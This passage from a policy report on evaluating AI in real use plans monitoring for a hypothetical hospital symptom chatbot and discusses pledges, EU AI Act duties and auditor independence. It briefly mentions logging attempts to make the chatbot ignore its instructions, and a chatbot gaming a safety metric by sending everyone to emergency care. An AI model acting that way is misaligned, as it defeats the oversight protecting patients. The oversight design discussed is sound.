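A case enters the database only if a victim or somebody else notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public. The start of this section described 12,000 cases of dangerous advice a week. If one victim in 100 blames the chatbot, and one in 100 of those reaches a reporter, about one case a week will appear in the news. The database would then include about 60 of the more than 600,000 cases a year. If its count doubled, the chatbot might have become more dangerous, or newspapers might have become more interested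 in such cases.

Rao and colleagues describe several further weaknesses. Each database has its own criteria, and people who want to report a problem may not know where to send it. Companies have little reason to report their own failures, since much of the relevant information is proprietary. Some harms also have no identifiable victim. For example, if a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to all patients who write in a second language, no single patient has an incident to report.

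An incident database also can't be used to calculate a rate, because it doesn't record how many sessions went well. Forty reports of bad advice would be alarming for a service with 4,000 users and unremarkable for one with 40 million. Health officials who monitor vaccines know roughly how many doses people have received, but usually only an AI system's developer or deployer knows how much it has been used. Incident reports are therefore best used as leads. A hospital that reads about a chatbot mistaking diabetic emergencies for stomach bugs can immediately test its own chatbot for the same error.

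### A plan for the hospital

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment until October, recommends that an organisation build its assessment around its own objectives. The hospital's main objective is for patients with an emergency to get treatment at least as quickly as they did before the chatbot.

Suppose that 2,000 people a week use the chatbot and that it advises 1,500 of them to stay at home.

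**Whom to observe.** Researchers should sit with patients of different ages and first languages who agree to it. Weidinger and colleagues point out that differences between groups in a small study may be early signs of unequal effects on a larger scale. Researchers should also spend time with the nurses who answer the chatbot's calls, on both day and night shifts, and talk to people who opened the chatbot and gave up. As in Thailand, they should ask whether any staff steer patients away from it, and why. Pop-up surveys are a weak substitute, because most people ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

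**What to log.** Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into six categories, which make a useful checklist:

| Category | What the hospital could record |
|---|---|
| Functionality | The advice in each conversation, and the version of the model, instructions and filter that produced it |
| Operations | Failures, slow replies, and the time from pressing the nurse button to reaching a nurse |
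| Human factors | Where patients stop reading or give up, and how often nurses overrule the advice |
| Security | Attempts to get at other patients' information or to make the chatbot ignore its instructions |
| Compliance | Who opened the stored conversations, and whether staff deleted them on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Emergency department crowding, nurse staffing, and results by age and language |

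Model version numbers are easy to forget to record and very hard to reconstruct later. If missed emergencies rise at a hospital in March, the hospital will want to know whether the developer changed the model in February.

If one in 3,000 patients whom the chatbot sends home has an emergency, it will miss about two emergencies a month. Doctors who read a random 100 of the 1,500 conversations each week would find one roughly every 30 weeks. The hospital should instead match all the conversations with death records and with its emergency admissions over the next few days. Matching would find a man who typed "bad heartburn since dinner" and died in the night, whom a search of the conversations for "chest pain" would miss.

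The chatbot must ask for a name or patient number so that the hospital can match records. The matching will miss people who refuse to give one and people who go to a different hospital. Staff could phone 50 patients a week to see how many cases it misses.

The hospital could offer the chatbot on its website in some weeks and only the nurse line in others, choosing the weeks at random. It should then compare everyone who visited the page in both groups of weeks, because people who finish a conversation may be healthier or more patient than those who give up. In six months it could learn a lot about common outcomes, such as the time from first message to treatment and the number of unnecessary emergency visits. Deaths are too rare for it to learn much about them this way, so it needs a separate rule for them.

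**When to stop.** The hospital should write the rule before launch, when nobody has yet had to defend the chatbot. Suppose the nurse line also missed about two emergencies a month. Even if the chatbot is no worse, the number will vary by chance. Some standard probability gives the consequences of two possible limits:

| Pause the chatbot after | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of noticing within a month that the rate has tripled |
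|---|---|---|
| 5 missed emergencies | About 5% | About 71% |
| 6 missed emergencies | About 2% | About 55% |

Five is probably the better limit, because a real alarm could save lives and a false one would make patients use the telephone for a few days. This holds only if patients can still reach a nurse by telephone, so the hospital should keep its nurse line fully staffed until it has trusted the chatbot for some time.

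Some events need a response before the next monthly count. After even one death to which its advice may have contributed, the chatbot should stop recommending home care until doctors have reviewed the case. If nobody answers the nurse button within ten minutes, the chatbot should tell the patient to ring the emergency number. A new version of the model should go through the original tests again and then be monitored more closely for a period. A senior nurse or doctor who did not commission the project should have the authority to switch the chatbot off without asking the supplier.

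The plan would take staff and money, and some of it would need ethical approval. One participant in NIST's workshops complained that organisations can take months to approve even a study exempt from the full rules on human subjects, so the hospital should apply well before launch. Rao and colleagues can't offer the hospital a tested method, because their report lists problems and the experts they consulted kept asking for guidance that doesn't yet exist. One of the report's outside reviewers was from Britain's AI Security Institute, so interest in such guidance extends beyond the United States.

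### What outsiders cannot see

Even a well-run hospital would have too few conversations to detect the harm described at the start of this section. At 2,000 conversations a week, a problem that affects 1 in 100,000 would come up about once a year, and the staff would reasonably treat it as a sad but isolated case. Fifty such hospitals using the same model would together see about one case a week, but someone would have to combine their cases to notice the pattern.

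The developer is the natural candidate because it supplies all fifty hospitals, but it has no medical records, and its contracts may forbid it to look at the conversations. Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers often don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them tell them. Each hospital knows only what happened to its own patients.

An outside researcher starts with less than either. She can put questions to the model, recruit volunteers, survey patients and collect news reports. Without data from the developer or the hospitals, she can't do any of the following:

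- draw a random sample of real conversations, and so estimate how often something goes wrong
- find out what happened to a patient after the conversation ended
- tell whether a change in results followed a change in the model, unless the developer announces it
- check a company's published figures against the records behind them

Volunteers can donate their conversations, but people who do so may differ from everyone else, as the researchers who practised on WildChat discovered.

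Privacy is a real obstacle to sharing activity logs, as well as a convenient excuse for withholding them. The logs can contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers not to share any data. Removing names isn't always enough. If a report said that a man in his sixties had consulted a certain hospital's chatbot at 11.40 on a Tuesday night and died before morning, his neighbours would know who he was.

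One way around this is to bring the researchers to the data. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk staff have. They can publish their assessments without approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data. This access is much deeper than the Insights pilot offered and should help METR judge the company's safety practices. METR still won't be able to learn how a hospital's patients fared, because Anthropic doesn't have that information.

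A group of hospitals could do something similar. Each could run the researcher's analysis on its own computers and send back only the totals, so that no patient's record left the hospital. But under the usual safeguard of withholding small numbers, a hospital with two deaths to report might have to leave them out. Hospitals already have committees that review unexpected deaths in confidence. A joint committee could read the individual files, decide whether the chatbot's advice had played a part, and publish one figure for all fifty hospitals.

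## Whether evaluation in real use can be promised or required

The New Delhi commitments of February 2026 are the closest developers have come to promising governments that they will study AI in use. At least four of the eleven known signatories have since published statistics on how people use their products, well before the June 2027 deadline. But most of that work had started before the companies signed, and it doesn't show whether using AI left anyone better or worse off.

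### What the signatories have published

Anthropic was reporting on the use of Claude before the pledge was announced in New Delhi. It published one report five weeks earlier, on 15 January (Anthropic, 2026). A brief based on the same data put India's share of Claude's use at 5.8%, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic.

OpenAI launched its own series, Signals, in the month of the summit. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an extension of earlier research and promises quarterly updates. The summit may have influenced the launch date, since the company also published a report on India that month. The 26 October edition, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), covers messages up to September but leaves out business accounts.

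Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, for example 63.4% in Singapore and 47.8% in France. The series also predates the pledge. Smith and Crampton, two Microsoft executives, cited an earlier edition in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026), two days before the companies signed. They also promised data for a World Bank index of AI adoption.

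If the pledge influenced any company, it was most likely Google, which published its first large usage study, ATLAS, on 23 July 2026, using conversations from April. But *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), which announced the study, does not mention New Delhi. Google may have started simply because its main rivals were already publishing such figures.

Comparable statistics from Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the four Indian signatories are hard to find, but those companies still have until June.

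*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) is based on almost 15 million interactions. It reports that nearly half of consultations on medical, legal, financial and government matters took place outside the hours of 9 to 5. At least two-thirds of the week falls outside those hours, so the share is not very striking, but it suggests that many people will want advice after a hospital's nurse line has closed. The paper acknowledges that the data can't show whether a conversation achieved what the user wanted.

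### Tests in more languages

The second New Delhi commitment, on multilingual and contextual evaluations, gives companies more freedom. The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026) reports that they will test "a subset of languages and cultural contexts" and may choose which AI systems to include. Hindustan Times' *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* describes the languages as under-represented. If the commitment itself doesn't include that restriction, a company could meet it by testing a model in a widely used language such as French.

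Here too, much of the work predates the pledge. Smith and Crampton had already announced that Microsoft was helping to extend the AILuminate safety benchmark to Asian languages, with a pilot set of 7,000 prompts in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Microsoft was also working with the Indian organisation Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project to develop Samiksha, a method for building tests around local speech and needs. The South First's *Anthropic opens Bengaluru office, announces major partnerships* reports that Anthropic is working with the same two organisations on evaluations in agriculture and law.

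Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the commitment but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. A health benchmark written for a Western country, for example, may contain few questions about tuberculosis, which is common in India, and translating the benchmark into Hindi wouldn't add any. The designers of Samiksha consulted community health workers, who know what words patients use and how long an answer they will read.

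Those consultations make for a better test, but it is still a capability evaluation.

### Who is keeping track

The summit's declaration set up no mechanism to track voluntary commitments, according to the Centre for Communication Governance's *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits*. The nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to follow progress on the commitments from all four summits, and in July it announced an online "Progress Hub". Large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, helped to found the group.

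The hub will open to the public in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit. Partnership on AI (2026) has invited organisations to document their own actions there, and plans an independent annual report based on the results. The report will probably matter more than the organisations' own entries, because a company that did nothing has no reason to submit one.

In May, participants in a workshop co-hosted by the Swiss government asked for firmer measures. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) lists their main requests: a public register showing who is responsible for each commitment and when it is due, a review between summits, and some independent monitoring. They discussed a traffic-light rating as one possible model.

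A rater could easily give Google a green light for publishing usage statistics. The multilingual commitment would be much harder to rate, because almost any test in any language would count as progress. A register can't fix that unless the companies promise something more specific.

LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others signed further pledges in Britain, the ten "Dumfries House Principles", six months before the New Delhi statistics are due.

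### Legal duties that reach the hospital

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring evaluation in use, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were to start applying in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

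The list includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, so the hospital's chatbot may well be on it. If the chatbot also counts as a medical device, the later date could apply to some of its duties. Four duties in the Act bear on real use:

| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Before first use, describe who could be affected, how the system might harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if things go wrong; notify the authority |
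| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | The organisation that uses the system | Watch how it operates, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and raise the alarm if it appears dangerous |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The system's provider | Collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Mainly the provider | Report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 days if somebody died |

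The impact assessment is a forecast, so a hospital could complete one by writing that patients "may receive incorrect advice" and that nurses will oversee the chatbot, without ever asking patients what happened after they used it. The assessment might still help, because a manager who has to describe the oversight could notice a gap in it, such as the nurse line closing at ten.

Post-market monitoring requires actual data, but providers have considerable freedom in how they plan the monitoring. One provider might match conversations with hospital admissions, while another might only have doctors grade a sample of answers. Neither that sample nor the duty to report incidents would reliably detect the case of the man who described his chest pain as heartburn.

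Responsibility also depends on who built each part of the system. As both provider and deployer, the hospital would probably have all four duties. The model's developer must supply technical documentation but doesn't have to monitor the hospital's patients. If the hospital had bought a finished chatbot, the vendor would be responsible for post-market monitoring but would depend on the hospital for information about how patients fared.

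In each case, the organisation with the duty lacks some of the evidence. The Act therefore requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most of its component suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs. For the hospital, the most useful term in that contract might be a requirement that the developer give two weeks' notice before changing the model.

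### A vague promise made checkable

The promise to strengthen contextual evaluations could become a duty that an outsider can check. Imagine ten hospitals in northern India that offer the same symptom chatbot in Hindi and English. A law might replace the promise as follows:

| Question | New Delhi promise | Checkable duty |
|---|---|---|
| Which system? | The company chooses | The symptom chatbot as patients use it, with its instructions, filter and nurse button |
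| Which population? | A subset of languages and cultural contexts | Every adult who uses it in Hindi or English over 26 weeks |
| Which outcome? | None named | How many people it advised to stay at home died or needed emergency treatment within 72 hours |
| Who measures? | The company | A university team chosen by the health ministry, using the hospitals' records and the developer's dates for model changes |
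| By when? | No date for evaluations | Nine months after the duty begins |
| What is published? | No stated requirement to publish results | Totals for each language, the method and the number of patients the team could not trace |
| What triggers action? | Nothing | If the Hindi rate is more than 1.5 times the English rate, the chatbot stops recommending home care in Hindi until doctors have reviewed the cases |

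The duty covers ten hospitals because one would produce too few cases. If each hospital's chatbot advises 1,500 people a week to stay at home, half of them in each language, ten hospitals will produce 195,000 such cases per language in 26 weeks. At one missed emergency per 3,000 cases, the team would expect about 65 missed emergencies in each language. If the chatbot were equally safe in both languages, the rule would be triggered by chance about 1% of the time. If it were twice as dangerous in Hindi, the rule would be triggered about 97% of the time.

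A single hospital would expect only six or seven missed emergencies in each language, and the same rule would raise a false alarm more than 20% of the time.

A high Hindi rate wouldn't prove that the chatbot was at fault, because the Hindi speakers might be older or live further from a hospital. The rule therefore leads to a review by doctors rather than a fine.

This clause doesn't require a statute. A developer could promise to pay for such a study, announce model changes in advance and accept the trigger. But it couldn't promise the result on its own, because the hospitals could refuse to take part. A binding rule, or a contract between the developer and the hospitals, could require both to contribute.

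### What precision costs

A precise duty can leave out cases its drafters didn't think of. This one doesn't cover patients who write in Awadhi, a language spoken around Lucknow, those who use a voice assistant, or those whose condition becomes an emergency on the fourth day.

It would also be easy to game. A chatbot that sent every user to the emergency department would never miss an emergency and would score perfectly, even if many of those users only had indigestion. The duty therefore also needs a limit on a second outcome, such as the share of users who make an unnecessary visit.

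Every addition makes the rule longer and harder to change. Legislators could let a health regulator revise the languages, outcomes and limits each year. But that would give companies a yearly chance to lobby, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons for weakening a limit.

### Paperwork and paid auditors

Compulsory assessments can easily become mere paperwork. If 8,000 organisations each file one and an authority has ten reviewers who need two working days for each, the reviewers will get through about 1,100 a year. The other 6,900 organisations could have copied theirs from a template without the reviewers noticing. New York City's law on hiring software showed that a disclosure rule may achieve little when officials hardly check compliance.

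Authorities can respond by inspecting a random sample thoroughly, or by making something valuable depend on the assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a process of the second kind in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare* (2022). Developers who wanted medical images from the National Health Service would have to assess the possible harms of their product and discuss them at a workshop with members of the public. A committee would then read the assessment and decide whether to provide the images, and it could refuse a careless developer. But the committee would have more power before a product exists than after it has reached patients, so the process would complement a study of outcomes rather than replace one.

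Auditing raises a different problem, because a firm that pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one the next year. Good evidence of this comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when the true figure was higher.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe their experiment with 473 of these plants. For one group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution.

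The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. It is also easier to measure smoke a second time than to recheck a judgement about whether a chatbot's safeguards are good enough. But regulators could make all three changes to AI audits fairly cheaply.

Compulsory audits, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports, would prevent a developer from avoiding an audit but not from choosing a lenient auditor. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the result would only partly help. An auditor that gets 40% of its income from one developer has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed, because it could lose the client after a harsh report.

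Public evaluators, such as staff at a government institute, don't depend on the company they evaluate for their salaries. But they may face pressure from ministers who want to attract AI investment, and they need to hire experts whom developers can pay far more. Bhatia and colleagues want evaluators from universities, civil society and government to work independently of developers. They object that companies' own access programmes let companies choose their evaluators. They also want to protect researchers who test models in good faith from legal threats, which would cost the public almost nothing.

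### Small clinics and unwelcome findings

A small clinic can't afford a field study and wouldn't learn much from one. If 40 people a week use its chatbot and the chatbot advises 30 of them to stay at home, it will miss about one emergency every two years at the rate used above, which is too few for any study to distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one.

The law could scale the duty to the risk and the number of users. The clinic might only have to keep its logs, report any death that may be connected with the chatbot and contribute its totals to a joint study. A company that supplies the same chatbot to 500 clinics should pay for that study, because it earns money from all of them and could recover the cost of a $500,000 study by charging each clinic $1,000 more. A chatbot that only books appointments wouldn't need such a study.

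The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report harm gives organisations a reason not to look for it. Suppose it costs a hospital $50,000 to match its chatbot's conversations with medical records, and any missed emergencies it finds will lead to $200,000 in legal and other costs. If it doesn't look, there is a 5% chance that a journalist or a bereaved family will uncover the problem, at a cost of $1 million. Looking would cost $250,000, compared with an average of $50,000 for not looking, so even a fairly conscientious hospital might postpone the study.

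Legislators can change this calculation by fining organisations that fail to do the matching. A $300,000 fine would raise the average cost of not looking to as much as $350,000. The fine would be easy to enforce, because a missing study is much easier to prove than a hidden harm. Legislators could also reduce penalties for problems that an organisation finds and reports promptly. This leniency shouldn't cover a hospital that finds a problem and leaves the chatbot running, and it shouldn't prevent injured patients from suing.

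A company also benefits less from ignorance if others can investigate. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. Under a similar rule for AI, a university team could apply to a regulator. The regulator would then order the developer to supply usage totals and the dates of model changes, and order the hospitals to run the team's analysis on their own records. Neither the developer nor the hospitals could stop the study by refusing to take part, though privacy would still limit what the team could see and publish.
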